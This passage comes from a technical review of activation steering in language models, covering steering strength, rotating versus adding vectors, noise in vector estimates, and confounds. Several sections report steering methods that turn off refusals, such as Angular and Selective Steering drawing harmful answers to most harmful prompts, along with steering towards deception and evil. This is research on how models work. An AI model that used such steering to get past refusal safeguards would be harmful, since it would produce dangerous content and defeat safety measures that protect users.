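Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. They steered towards 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying, maths and sycophancy (flattering the user). For each concept, a language model wrote 500 texts that showed it. Another 500 texts, used for contrast, either showed the opposite or came from running the steered model on an empty prompt.

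The rise and fall of individual words appeared across models and concepts. At α = 200, the likeliest tokens were mostly related to the target concept, such as "ecstatic" and "laughter" for joy or "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for maths. They were less closely related to it when the researchers steered an early layer. Repeating the tests with only 10 texts on each side gave the same patterns.

Loss also changed as predicted. On a million tokens of web text, it formed a U around α = 0 in every model and levelled off at large strengths. Scores on MMLU, the broad exam, fell as steering towards evil grew stronger.

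The S-curve matched the results less well. The researchers sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength and used another model, Gemma 3 12B, to judge whether the concept was present. Most curves were roughly S-shaped, but steering early layers gave erratic results, Llama 2 was less consistent than other models, and the curves for lying were less clean than those for joy. In some settings, a punctuation mark became the most likely token, and the output degenerated.

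When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, its evil score rose, dipped and rose again as steering got stronger. The first rise was mostly false, because the judge had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. Giving the judge a stricter instruction with examples removed much of that rise.

Under its standard instruction, the judge also counted any word linked to the concept, even in a nonsensical sentence. A model that produced only strings of happy words would score 100% for joy. These S-curves therefore show how often the concept appears in the output, whether or not the answer is usable.

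*Time in the Residual Stream* (2026), a study of how language models represent time horizons, reports much cleaner curves. S-curves fitted to a probability at steering strengths from 0 to 1 had a median R² of 0.99999 across 468 fits. The transition along these curves was sharper in later layers.

### Fifty behaviours at twenty strengths

Tests that also score text quality show that the useful range of strengths can be narrow. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20, using difference-of-means vectors built at layer 15. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the target trait, for fluency and consistency, and for relevance to the question.

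The trait score peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined. Fluency and relevance fell from the start and approached zero at high strengths. Strong steering weakened most behaviours but helped a few, mainly those involving formatting.

The type of behaviour also made a large difference. Bas and Novak compared the average trait score under steering with the score from simply telling the same model how to behave:

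| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Social types, such as pirates and vegans | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a disposition the model already has but cannot supply the knowledge needed to play a particular person. The results for public figures fit this conclusion, since they were also the worst in the strength sweep. The results for the other types are less clear. In the sweep, social types and formatting reached the highest peaks, while personality traits and misaligned behaviour peaked lower and declined earlier. Bas and Novak don't reconcile this ranking with their averages, so only the weakness on public figures is well supported.

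Steering greatly reduced text quality. Average relevance was 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models, and the score for fluency and consistency was 49.3, compared with about 88. These averages cover all trials, which may include strengths well past the useful range, so they may overstate how much careful steering reduces quality.

Bas and Novak also varied the number of examples used to build a vector. With about 10 examples, the trait score peaked at a low strength. With 100 or more, the score kept rising as strength increased, and quality collapsed at a higher strength. They attribute this to lower noise in the vector, which would fit the noisy-channel account.

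A shorter steering vector could also explain this result. The raw difference between positive and negative examples shrank as the number of examples grew, as expected when random error adds length to a vector. The same α then gives a smaller push, so quality would collapse at a higher α even if the direction had not improved. Plotting the results against relative strength c would distinguish the two explanations. The paper shows this result for only one behaviour, the vegan persona.

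Across the 50 behaviours, the separation between positive and negative examples didn't predict how well a vector would steer. Its correlation with the trait score was −0.045, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### Instruction following falls as strength rises

AXBENCH measures steering on ordinary user requests. Wu and colleagues steered two Gemma-2 models towards 500 concepts at each of two layers per model, using 14 strengths. A judge model gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was their harmonic mean, which is zero if any of the three is zero.

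With every steering method, instruction following fell steadily as strength rose. The concept score rose and then fell when the researchers steered an earlier layer, but mostly kept rising when they steered a later one. The large-α limit suggests a reason. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that the tokens that take over at extreme strength are more closely related to the target when the vector comes from a middle or late layer. A model saturated by such a vector therefore still produces concept words that a judge can find.

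Even at the best strength for each concept, the difference of means averaged an overall score of 0.239 out of 2, compared with 0.894 for prompting. Sparse autoencoders scored 0.165, but that result now seems to understate how well they can steer. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled data to pick autoencoder features and chose a separate strength for each. The autoencoders then came close to LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but still trailed prompting.

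*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar sweep on three models with about 3 billion parameters each. The table shows the results for difference-of-means vectors on 100 concepts. Each cell gives the concept score, then a quality score that combines fluency and instruction following. Both scores run from 0 to 2.

| Steering factor | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 2.5 3B | SmolLM3 3B |
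|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 / 1.44 | 0.29 / 1.77 | 0.29 / 1.71 |
| 0.4 | 0.82 / 0.25 | 0.33 / 1.77 | 0.34 / 1.59 |
| 1 | 0.96 / 0.09 | 0.61 / 1.47 | 0.80 / 0.69 |
| 1.5 | 1.02 / 0.06 | 0.94 / 0.92 | 0.92 / 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.04 / 0.05 | 0.97 / 0.47 | 0.89 / 0.19 |
| 6 | 1.11 / 0.03 | 0.83 / 0.06 | 0.27 / 0.01 |

In Qwen, raising the factor from 1 to 1.5 greatly increases the concept score but also greatly reduces quality. Raising it from 1.5 to 2 barely increases the concept score and halves quality again. Pythia loses most of its quality by the time the factor reaches 0.4, but this doesn't necessarily mean it is more fragile, because the factor is not a relative strength.

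As steering gets stronger, the concept score keeps rising in Pythia, drops slightly in Qwen and falls back to its unsteered level in SmolLM3. All three models were tested with the same recipe, concepts and judge, so differences in scoring cannot explain why some sweeps produce an S-curve and others an upside-down U. Castillo and colleagues note that the judge was finding traces of the concept in Pythia's output even though it was no longer coherent language.

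### Choosing a strength

The theory narrows the range of possible steering strengths, but one still has to search for a good one. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the largest strength α before the output clearly degenerates, then searching below it for the value that makes the concept appear most often while keeping the increase in loss under a fixed limit.

Many researchers already choose the steering strength in a similar way. Subbiah and colleagues tried whole-number strengths from 1 to 5 at two layers, then searched around the best one in steps of 0.1. Among the settings with an average text-quality score of at least 75 out of 100, they kept the one that expressed the trait most strongly. Each test used only five questions, so the chosen strength may suit those questions better than others.

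Such a limit also affects how reliable steering appears. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports that personality traits rise steadily with α, but it excluded every setting that raised perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, by more than 50%. The steady rise therefore describes only the useful range. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) shows that a model's questions matched the desired type more closely as α rose, but large values damaged fluency and format.

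The total amount of steering also depends on how many token positions receive the vector. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) steered a random share of token positions. In a test of reducing toxic language in Gemma 2 2B, perplexity and repetition rose steadily with that share. In a test of steering towards fear, the best α tended to rise as the share fell. Two experiments with the same α can therefore apply very different amounts of steering if one changes only the last prompt token and the other changes every token.

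Standard quality scores can miss some of the damage. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), steering towards compassion with one of three methods lengthened answers from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at strengths of 4 and above, while steering towards honesty left answer length stable.

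## Does the harm come from lengthening the activation or from turning it?

Adding a steering vector turns an activation towards the vector and usually lengthens it. Rescaling the activation to its original length should restore text quality if the harm comes from the extra length, but won't help if it comes from turning too far. Most of the evidence points to turning, and in one careful experiment some extra length reduced the damage.

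### The geometry of adding a vector

The calculation is simplest when the steering vector is perpendicular to the activation. If the activation has length 1, the added vector has length c, where c is the relative strength. By Pythagoras, the new length is √(1 + c²), and the activation turns by arctan c. The next layer's normalisation then divides everything by the new length, which shrinks the original content to 1/√(1 + c²) of its usual size.

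| Relative strength c | New length | Angle turned | Original content after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 27° | 0.89 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 45° | 0.71 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 63° | 0.45 |

Normalisation at the input of the next layer undoes the lengthening but doesn't restore the lost content. At c = 1, that layer receives the original content at 0.71 of its usual size, whether or not someone rescales the activation first.

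Length still matters in the residual stream because later layers add their own results to the activation, and lengthening it gives those results less influence over the output. Suppose c = 1 and later layers add a vector half as long as the original activation, at right angles to everything else. After ordinary steering, this contribution has a size of 0.33 in the final normalised activation. If we first shrink the steered activation back to its original length, the size is 0.45, the same as without steering.

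Real steering vectors are rarely at exact right angles to the activation. *Spherical Steering* (You, Deng and Chen, 2026) gives a general formula for the change in length. In terms of relative strength c, steering multiplies the activation's length by √(1 + 2ck + c²), where k is the cosine of the angle between the vector and the activation. In the tax-form example, k is 0.72, because the activation already points partly towards joy. At c = 0.45, the joy vector lengthens the activation by 36% and turns it by 13°. A vector of the same length at right angles would lengthen it by only 10% but turn it by 24°. The same steering strength can therefore turn some activations much further than others.

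### Rotating instead of adding

Several recent methods turn the activation without changing its length. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, argue that this removes the need to tune steering strength to the activation length at each layer, and that normalisation makes direction matter more than length.

Angular Steering rotates the part of an activation that lies in a particular plane to a chosen angle and leaves the rest unchanged. The plane is defined by a difference-of-means vector for the behaviour and the main direction along which that vector varies between layers. Vu and Nguyen applied the rotation after every normalisation step that precedes attention or a feedforward network. When they moved the angle through a full circle, models went from refusing harmful requests to complying and back again. An adaptive version rotates only activations that already point towards the behaviour.

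Spherical Steering rotates the whole activation along the shortest arc towards the steering vector. If the two start at right angles, rotating halfway leaves the original content at 0.71 of its size, the same as addition at c = 1, and rotating all the way removes it. Spherical Steering also has a gate that rotates an activation only if it leans away from the target, and rotates it further the more it leans away.

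With well-chosen settings, Spherical Steering worked better than addition. On TruthfulQA, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's average multiple-choice score from 38% to 53%, while adding a difference-of-means vector raised the score to 41%. Spherical Steering also slightly improved the model's written answers. The gate accounts for some of the advantage, especially at high settings. The quality of Qwen 2.5 7B's written answers held steady up to the maximum rotation setting of 1 with the gate, but fell sharply past 0.6 without it.

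### Text can collapse at constant length

You et al. also tested stronger rotation with a looser gate. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B's written answers were true and how often they were informative.

| Rotation setting | True | Informative |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 92% |
| 0.6 | 75% | 72% |
| 0.8 | 94% | 25% |
| 1.0 | 97% | 12% |

The answers became almost always true and almost never informative, though no activation changed in length. Lengthening can't have caused this collapse.

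Angular Steering failed in other ways. Without the adaptive rule, two 3-billion-parameter models produced incoherent text over a wide range of angles. Llama 3.2 3B inserted refusal phrases in various languages, and Qwen 2.5 3B did so mainly in Chinese, although the prompts were in English. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters stayed coherent. Even with the adaptive rule, Qwen 2.5 3B lost accuracy on general benchmarks between 160° and 280°, and Gemma 2 9B responded only weakly to steering. Vu and Nguyen attribute the trouble in small models to overlap between features, but they didn't test this directly.

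In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo (2026) responded by rotating activations only in some layers. They project the average activation for harmful prompts and the average for harmless prompts onto the steering direction, and choose the layers where the two projections have opposite signs. In the other layers, the direction doesn't clearly separate the two kinds of prompt, so rotation may disturb the model for little gain.

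Across eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, perplexity stayed below Dang and Ngo's threshold at every angle. In Qwen 2.5 3B, ordinary Angular Steering at its best angle drew harmful answers to 51% of harmful prompts but reduced accuracy on school maths problems from 88% to zero. Selective Steering drew harmful answers to 85% and left maths accuracy unchanged. With Selective Steering, however, Llama 3.1 8B repeated itself about as much as before, and repetition in Gemma 2 9B varied widely between angles.

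Dang and Ngo also mistakenly blame the earlier failures on changes in length. Angular Steering replaces the part of the activation in the plane with another part of equal length and leaves the rest alone, so the total length can't change. Their proof shows that setting the angle to 0° changes the activation, but they wrongly infer from this that the length changes too. The experiment they designed to test length therefore compares turning every activation *to* the same angle with turning every activation *by* the same angle.

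Dang and Ngo's comparison of layers is more informative, because it uses one type of rotation throughout. In Qwen 2.5 3B, rotating activations in the selected layers produced harmful answers to 85% of harmful prompts, compared with 55% when rotating in all layers and 0% in a random half of them. They used the angle that worked best for the selected layers, which favours their method, but the differences can't come from the activations' length.

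### Is length irrelevant?

A model can represent a concept in the direction of its activations and still need their length for other purposes. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) either turned each activation of Pythia 410M, a small open model, in a random direction or made it longer or shorter. They moved the activation the same distance in both cases and repeated this in eight middle layers.

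When Vardhan and Teja moved activations by about 5% of their length, turning raised the loss 42.9 times as much as rescaling. At the largest distance, close to the full length of a typical activation, the ratio was only 1.4. Rescaling did more harm to grammar. With a move of about a quarter of the activation's length, it reduced accuracy on subject–verb agreement from 89.5% to 69.1%, while turning reduced it only to 87.9%. They found different patterns in models with RMSNorm, the normalisation used in Llama, Qwen and Gemma, so these ratios may not apply to those models.

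### Setting angle and length separately

*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) provides the most direct test on steering itself. It compares six methods on seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using datasets for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment.

| Method | Keeps the original length? | Sets the same final angle for every token? |
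|---|---|---|
| Ordinary addition | No | No |
| Addition, then rescaling | Yes | No |
| Addition with a separate strength for each token | No | Yes |
| Rotation by a fixed amount | Yes | No |
| Rotation to a fixed angle | Yes | Yes |
| Rotation to a fixed angle, then multiplying the length by β | Only at β = 1 | Yes |

For each model and dataset, all six methods used the same difference-of-means vector, built from 256 pairs of examples, and the same layer, three-quarters of the way through the model. Aparin and Gaintseva matched the methods by γ, the cosine of the angle between the steered activation and the vector. For methods that don't set this angle separately for each token, they matched the average. They measured perplexity on 200 Wikipedia passages and general knowledge on 300 MMLU questions.

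They first checked two assumptions behind rotation. Simple classifiers could identify the concepts almost equally well with or without the activations' lengths, but were close to chance when given length alone. This supports the assumption that these concepts are encoded in direction. The assumption that activations all have about the same length had less support. At the steered layer, the standard deviation of length was 6% to 9% of the mean in Llama and Qwen but 53% in Gemma 2 9B. The later *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) still treats lengths as tightly concentrated, which describes Gemma poorly. Rotation doesn't need this assumption if it keeps each activation at its own length.

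The last method in the table gives the cleanest evidence because it changes length without changing the angle. The next table shows perplexity as a multiple of its unsteered value, averaged over models and datasets. Its second column gives the relative strength at which adding the vector would produce the same angle, if the activation started at right angles to the vector.

| γ | Equivalent c | β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 |
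|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 |

At γ = 0.7, making the activation 20% longer reduced perplexity from 152 to 84 times its normal value. This length was the best of the four in all 70 comparisons at that angle, and it slightly improved the score on the target concept. Perplexity was still falling at β = 1.2, the largest value tested, so the best length may be greater.

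The angle had a much larger effect than the length. At constant length, raising γ from 0.3 to 0.7 multiplied perplexity by almost 90. At γ = 0.7, the extra length divided perplexity by only 1.8, which left the model badly broken, at 84 times its normal perplexity. Measured as loss, the logarithm of perplexity, the extra length removed roughly an eighth of the damage. The stronger rotation also brought little benefit, since the gain on the target concept was 6.0 percentage points at γ = 0.3, 6.7 at 0.5 and 3.5 at 0.7.

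Adding the vector with a separate strength for each token produced the same directions as rotating activations to a fixed angle, but made the activations longer. For an activation that starts at right angles to the vector, reaching γ = 0.7 by addition multiplies its length by 1.4. At high γ, addition led to much lower perplexity than rotation at constant length and usually preserved more general knowledge.

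With ordinary addition, however, restoring the original length made little difference. Rotating by a fixed amount did much worse than adding and then rescaling, although both methods keep the original length. This may be partly because they spread the turning differently across tokens. In Llama and Qwen, the first token's activation can be far longer than the others, so adding a fixed vector hardly turns it, while a fixed rotation turns it as far as any other.

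Other experiments support restoring the activation's original length. *A Coin Flip Per Token* reports a consistent and sizeable benefit from doing so after adding the steering vector, with all other settings fixed. In *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026), a study of steering for safety, rotation protected against harmful prompts better than a matched additive method, but the two methods also moved activations in different patterns. Rescaling may therefore help in some set-ups, but it doesn't prevent the failures of strong steering in general.

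### Does extra length add capacity?

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that an activation's length partly determines how much information it can hold. If so, rotating an activation strongly without lengthening it leaves too little room for the information needed for fluent text, and lengthening it adds room. They present this as a hypothesis and did not test it separately.

The hypothesis can't be right about the input to the next layer. Multiplying the whole activation by β scales the steered concept and the remaining content equally, and normalisation then removes β. The next layer receives the same input at β = 1.2 as at β = 1, so the larger β makes no extra room for either.

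Extra length can act only by changing the balance in the residual stream between what is already there and what later layers add. It may help because later additions dilute the original content less, which would be a version of the capacity idea. Alternatively, later layers may respond badly to an activation that has turned too far, and extra length may weaken the effect of their harmful outputs. This second explanation fits the rival account of steering, in which unnatural activations cause the damage. Reducing the later layers' outputs one at a time could show whether those outputs cause harm. The experiments steered at only one depth, so they also leave open whether extra length helps when more layers follow.

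### How much of the harm is overload?

If overload means only that the steering vector crowds out the original content, it explains why strong steering does harm whether or not the activation's length is preserved, because for a given angle the next layer receives the same mixture of vector and original content either way. It also fits the collapse of Spherical Steering. Turning the activation all the way to the vector produces the same state as adding the vector at extreme strength, where the prompt no longer affects the output.

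But the harm also varies even when the amount of crowding out stays the same. In another experiment, Aparin and Gaintseva kept both γ and length constant and turned only the remaining content, by about 11°. This raised perplexity by 22% on average. Turning the content in random directions did less damage than turning it along directions in which activations normally vary a lot.

Angular Steering is even harder to explain by overload. It made small models incoherent, even though it leaves everything outside its two-dimensional plane at full size. The rotation can erase information inside the plane, but it doesn't displace the rest of the prompt. Restricting it to certain layers prevented much of the damage, so the harm also depends on how particular layers respond. Overload can therefore explain some unavoidable harm from turning an activation a long way, but not why the harm differs so much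 between models, layers and directions.

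## How much failure comes from a poorly estimated vector?

A steering vector is estimated from a limited set of examples, so steering may fail because the vector points in the wrong direction. With a hundred or more examples, random error explains little of the failure. Errors that all the examples share cause more of it, because adding examples of the same kind doesn't reduce them.

### How random error shrinks

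Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, define a signal-to-noise ratio for the examples behind a vector. The signal is the difference between the two class averages, and the noise is the variation among examples of the same class:

SNR = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖² / (Tr Σ₊ + Tr Σ₋)

The numerator is the squared length of the difference-of-means vector v. Each term in the denominator is the variance of one class, summed over all activation dimensions.

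Suppose we have n independent examples of each class. Each class average then misses its true value by a random error, whose squared length is on average the total variance of the class divided by n. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves the same 1/n rule for a vector with only one side sampled at random. The estimated vector is therefore v plus an error e, and the average squared length of e is ‖v‖²/(n·SNR). If the noise spreads over many of the activation's thousands of dimensions, e is almost at right angles to v. By Pythagoras, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true vectors is then given by

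cos² ≈ n·SNR / (1 + n·SNR)

| SNR | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.995 | over 0.999 |

Even a poor estimate consists of the full vector v plus an error. With ten examples per side and an SNR of 0.1, the error is about as long as v, so steering adds the intended push and another of about the same length in an arbitrary direction. The extra push may harm the text, but the behaviour should still appear, as it did with ten texts per side in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*.

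The formula overestimates the error for paired examples, such as one question with two different answers. Subtracting one member of a pair from the other cancels whatever they share, which leaves less noise to average out.

### Vectors settle, but steering stays unreliable

Braun's (2025) master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how quickly steering vectors stabilize as example pairs are added. It extends *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* and uses the same model, Llama 2 7B Chat, and the same 36 multiple-choice datasets. For each dataset, Braun built a reference vector from 500 pairs of examples, then rebuilt it from smaller random subsets. With 100 pairs, the cosine with the reference exceeded 0.9 for most datasets, and with 150 pairs it exceeded 0.95. These cosines are slightly inflated because the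 subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference.

Braun steered with vectors built from 250 pairs, so the vectors had little random error. Steering still moved the model's answers in the wrong direction on about a third of the test questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset.

Some types of prompt produced stable vectors from even fewer pairs. When Braun used instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait, without adding an answer to the prompt, vectors from ten pairs already had a cosine above 0.9 with the reference. But steering was still unreliable. Across all seven types of prompt, it moved between 29% and 43% of the questions the wrong way.

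A vector can also be stable for the wrong reason. If every positive example begins with one instruction and every negative example with another, the wording of those instructions adds the same component to every activation difference. The vector then settles after few examples, but it partly represents that wording.

### Errors that more examples don't remove

A confound is a property that accompanies the behaviour in all the examples. If it shifts the positive activations by a further vector b, the difference of means approaches v + b as the number of examples grows. If b is perpendicular to v and equally long, the estimate's cosine with the true vector v stays at 0.71 even with a million examples, no better than ten examples give at an SNR of 0.1 without the confound. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), a method for building contrasting prompts automatically, lists length, syntax, answer format and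 task framing among the properties that often differ between positive and negative prompts.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, introduced a confound on purpose to measure the harm it caused. They built vectors for ten AXBENCH concepts from two sets of examples of equal size. One set kept the natural mix of topics, and about 90% of the other came from a single group of related topics. Each vector was the average activation for a concept minus the mean of the averages for all the concepts.

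The vector estimated from the skewed examples had a cosine of 0.85 with the direction of the overrepresented topic, and its AXBENCH score fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. When Xenos and colleagues removed the topic direction from the vector, the score recovered to 0.583, so the vector still contained the useful signal, but the topic direction had masked it.

That repair required knowing the confound, but Xenos and colleagues also developed a method that does not. It finds directions along which activations for the target concept vary widely but activations for other concepts do not, and keeps only the part of the vector that lies along those directions. It scored 0.543 with the skewed examples, a loss of 12%.

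On the full benchmark with Llama 3.1 8B, the method scored 0.78, compared with about 0.31 for the ordinary difference of means and 0.97 for prompting. Confounds may not fully explain the gain over the difference of means, because the method also replaces the usual contrast set with the average over all concepts. In the planted test, where both vectors used that average, filtering improved the score only slightly when the topics were balanced.

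A confound can even improve test results if the test has the same confound. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* describes a small Llama model that had to judge whether a statement follows from a premise or contradicts it. It always answered "entailment", so it accepted that if Alice is married to Bob, then Alice is married to Alice. The steering vector was the average activation when models answered correctly minus the average when they failed. On contradictions, the correct answer was almost always the label "contradiction", so the vector mainly represented that label.

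Adding the vector only to the types of problem that the model had failed raised its accuracy on them to 100%, but the same vector cut accuracy on valid inferences from 99.6% to 40.4%. More examples of the same kind would only have given a more precise estimate of the label direction.

### Does SNR predict steerability?

Bhattarai and Alhanai tested whether SNR predicts how well a vector will steer. They used six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and 38 multiple-choice datasets: 26 on personality and attitudes, five on truthfulness and seven on safety. Across the models' layers, they computed the vector and its SNR from half of each dataset and measured steerability on the other half.

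SNR and steerability had a correlation of 0.76 overall and between 0.69 and 0.82 within each model. The correlation was still 0.74 after controlling for either the dataset or the layer. SNR also predicted steerability better than more elaborate measures of the shape of the two activation distributions.

Part of this correlation may be built into the measurements. One unit of α adds the whole vector, so a longer vector gives a bigger push and tends to raise steerability. Bhattarai and Alhanai separately checked the squared length of the vector, which is the numerator of the SNR, on the personality and attitude datasets:

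| Model | Correlation of steerability with squared length | Correlation of steerability with SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.03 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.12 | 0.65 |

Length alone can't explain the results for the Llama models, but relative strength might. A vector with a high SNR is long compared with the spread of the activations, so it is probably also long compared with the activations themselves. The same α would then push them harder. Bas and Novak's test of different numbers of examples had the same ambiguity, and a comparison at equal c would resolve it in both cases.

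To find out why SNR predicts steerability, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations with a known target direction. Each activation combined the target feature with 20 to 120 other features, drawn at random from a dictionary of overlapping directions. The two classes differed only in the average strength of the target feature. Across 6,000 runs, SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the estimated and true directions. Its correlation was −0.33 with the number of active features and about zero with the maximum overlap between features.

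The 0.91 is expected from the averaging formula, because with a fixed number of examples the cosine depends only on SNR. The synthetic data were also much noisier than Braun's. With 400 examples a side, the formula gives a cosine of only about 0.85 in the easiest settings and far less in the hardest, whereas Braun's vectors stabilized with fewer than 400 pairs. The synthetic test therefore shows that SNR detects large random error, but such error probably doesn't explain the difference between good and bad datasets when each has hundreds of examples.

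SNR can't detect a confound either, because a confound usually makes the difference between the averages longer, which raises SNR. The artificial data had no confounds, since the other features had the same distribution in both classes. For the same reason, the near-zero result for overlap is not evidence about the side effects that even a perfectly estimated vector can have.

Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, that they tested only multiple-choice questions, and that they didn't check whether steering harmed fluency. The multiple-choice format may matter a great deal, because how well the examples separated didn't predict success in Bas and Novak's open-ended tests.

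### Inconsistent direction matters more than inconsistent size

A steering vector is the average of the differences in activations between paired examples. Braun compared these differences and found that steering had larger effects and reversed fewer answers in datasets where they pointed in similar directions. Steering also worked better in datasets whose positive and negative activations overlapped less along the steering direction.

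The lengths of the differences mattered much less. Relative to the average for their dataset, they varied by about the same amount in datasets that were easy and hard to steer. But averaging removed more of this length in the datasets that were hard to steer, because differences pointing in conflicting directions cancelled. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. These ratios imply that a typical difference lies about 60° from the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than 75° from it in the least steerable.

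Such a vector can still be a precise estimate of the average difference. Even at a ratio of four, applying the averaging formula to the differences from 250 pairs gives a cosine of about 0.97, although few individual pairs resemble the average.

On Braun's account, the answer letters that Tan and colleagues blamed for some of the variation between inputs are one case of this. Even when the letters balance out in the average, they pull the individual differences in opposite directions.

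Like SNR, agreement between differences affects the length of the vector, which could explain why it predicts the size of the effect. Its link with reversed answers is stronger evidence, because a shorter vector in the right direction should weaken an effect without reversing it. But Braun tested only one model and couldn't show that disagreement causes the failures.

Braun concludes that better training data can't fix unreliable steering, because some behaviours don't correspond to a single direction. Braun's results with seven types of prompt support this. Vectors from different types had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86 for the same behaviour, yet the same datasets tended to be easy or hard to steer whichever type was used. But all seven types used the same multiple-choice questions, and in experiments on open-ended text, the source of the activations made a large difference.

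### Where the activations come from

Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) varied the text and token positions they took activations from in *Where Steering Signals Come From*. They steered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters towards mentioning particular things, adopting a style, refusing requests or giving nonsensical answers. An answer counted as a success only if it showed the behaviour and was readable. The table gives the average success rate across several ways of building the vector.

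| Text that supplied the activations | Last token only | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer alone | 0.216 | 0.198 |

Suppose the goal is to make a model use emojis. Activations from an answer full of emojis gave weak steering vectors, while activations from just before the answer, after the model had read an instruction to use emojis, gave much stronger ones. Ye and colleagues conclude that the best activations represent what the model is about to do rather than what has already appeared in the text.

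Vectors averaged over every token of an answer were the weakest of all, even though averaging should reduce random variation, so their weakness must come mainly from what those activations represent. Each score is the best from a search over layers and strengths, which biases the absolute numbers upward. But vectors from just before the answer still beat those from answers alone when Ye and colleagues chose the settings on separate questions.

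Activations from just before an answer also contain material unrelated to the behaviour, such as the topic of the question and the opening words of the reply. Ye and colleagues removed this material by running the model again on the same question and opening words, without the instruction or examples that called for the behaviour, and subtracting the resulting activations. Compared with subtracting ordinary negative examples, this raised the success rate of vectors built by averaging from 0.60 to 0.86 in Gemma 2 9B, from 0.35 to 0.55 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.58 to 0.73 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The closer match corrected an error that ordinary negative examples had left in the vector.

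### Choosing the training data

In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) propose building the vector from the model's fine-tuning data. They tested this on refusal with Tülu 3 8B, whose fine-tuning data are public. They built each vector from 128 requests that were refused in the data and 128 that were complied with. The score is the share of prompts on which at least one tested strength changed the response as intended, averaged over making the model comply with harmful requests and making it refuse harmless ones.

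Vectors from three Tülu datasets in the model's own training data scored 0.924 to 0.990, and vectors from four outside datasets scored 0.730 to 0.977. Training on the data doesn't seem to explain this advantage. The datasets ranked in nearly the same order on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which isn't known to have been trained on any of them, and the Tülu datasets' average lead was slightly larger there. Examples that Tülu's developers left out of one training dataset also worked as well as those they included. The Tülu datasets may contain clearer examples of refusal and compliance.

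When the fine-tuning data aren't public, Bodin and colleagues suggest guessing which examples a model was fine-tuned on, using statistical tests such as how predictable the responses are to the model. They prove that this reduces the error in the vector if the tests pick out training examples more often than others and don't otherwise distort the selection. On Tülu, the examples ranked highest by these tests did slightly better than random ones. On Llama, examples chosen by one such test scored only 0.489, compared with 0.943 for random examples, so a bad selection rule can be much worse than random sampling.

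With 128 refusals and 128 compliant answers, the score depended little on which examples were drawn. Ten random draws of this size from the combined datasets gave scores between 0.949 and 0.981 on Tülu, a spread of about 3 percentage points, whereas switching from one dataset to another changed the score by as much as 26 points.

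## Does overlap between features explain the side effects?

Even a steering vector that exactly matches its target feature can disturb other features that overlap with it. Chance overlap could help explain why text collapses at high strength, but it seems too weak to cause most side effects at ordinary strengths. Overlap between particular features matters more, though it only partly predicts which behaviours change.

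### A false reading on every other feature

Suppose each feature j has a direction f_j of length 1, and a later layer reads the feature by taking the inner product of f_j with the activation (multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results). Steering changes the reading to

⟨h + αv, f_j⟩ = ⟨h, f_j⟩ + α⟨v, f_j⟩

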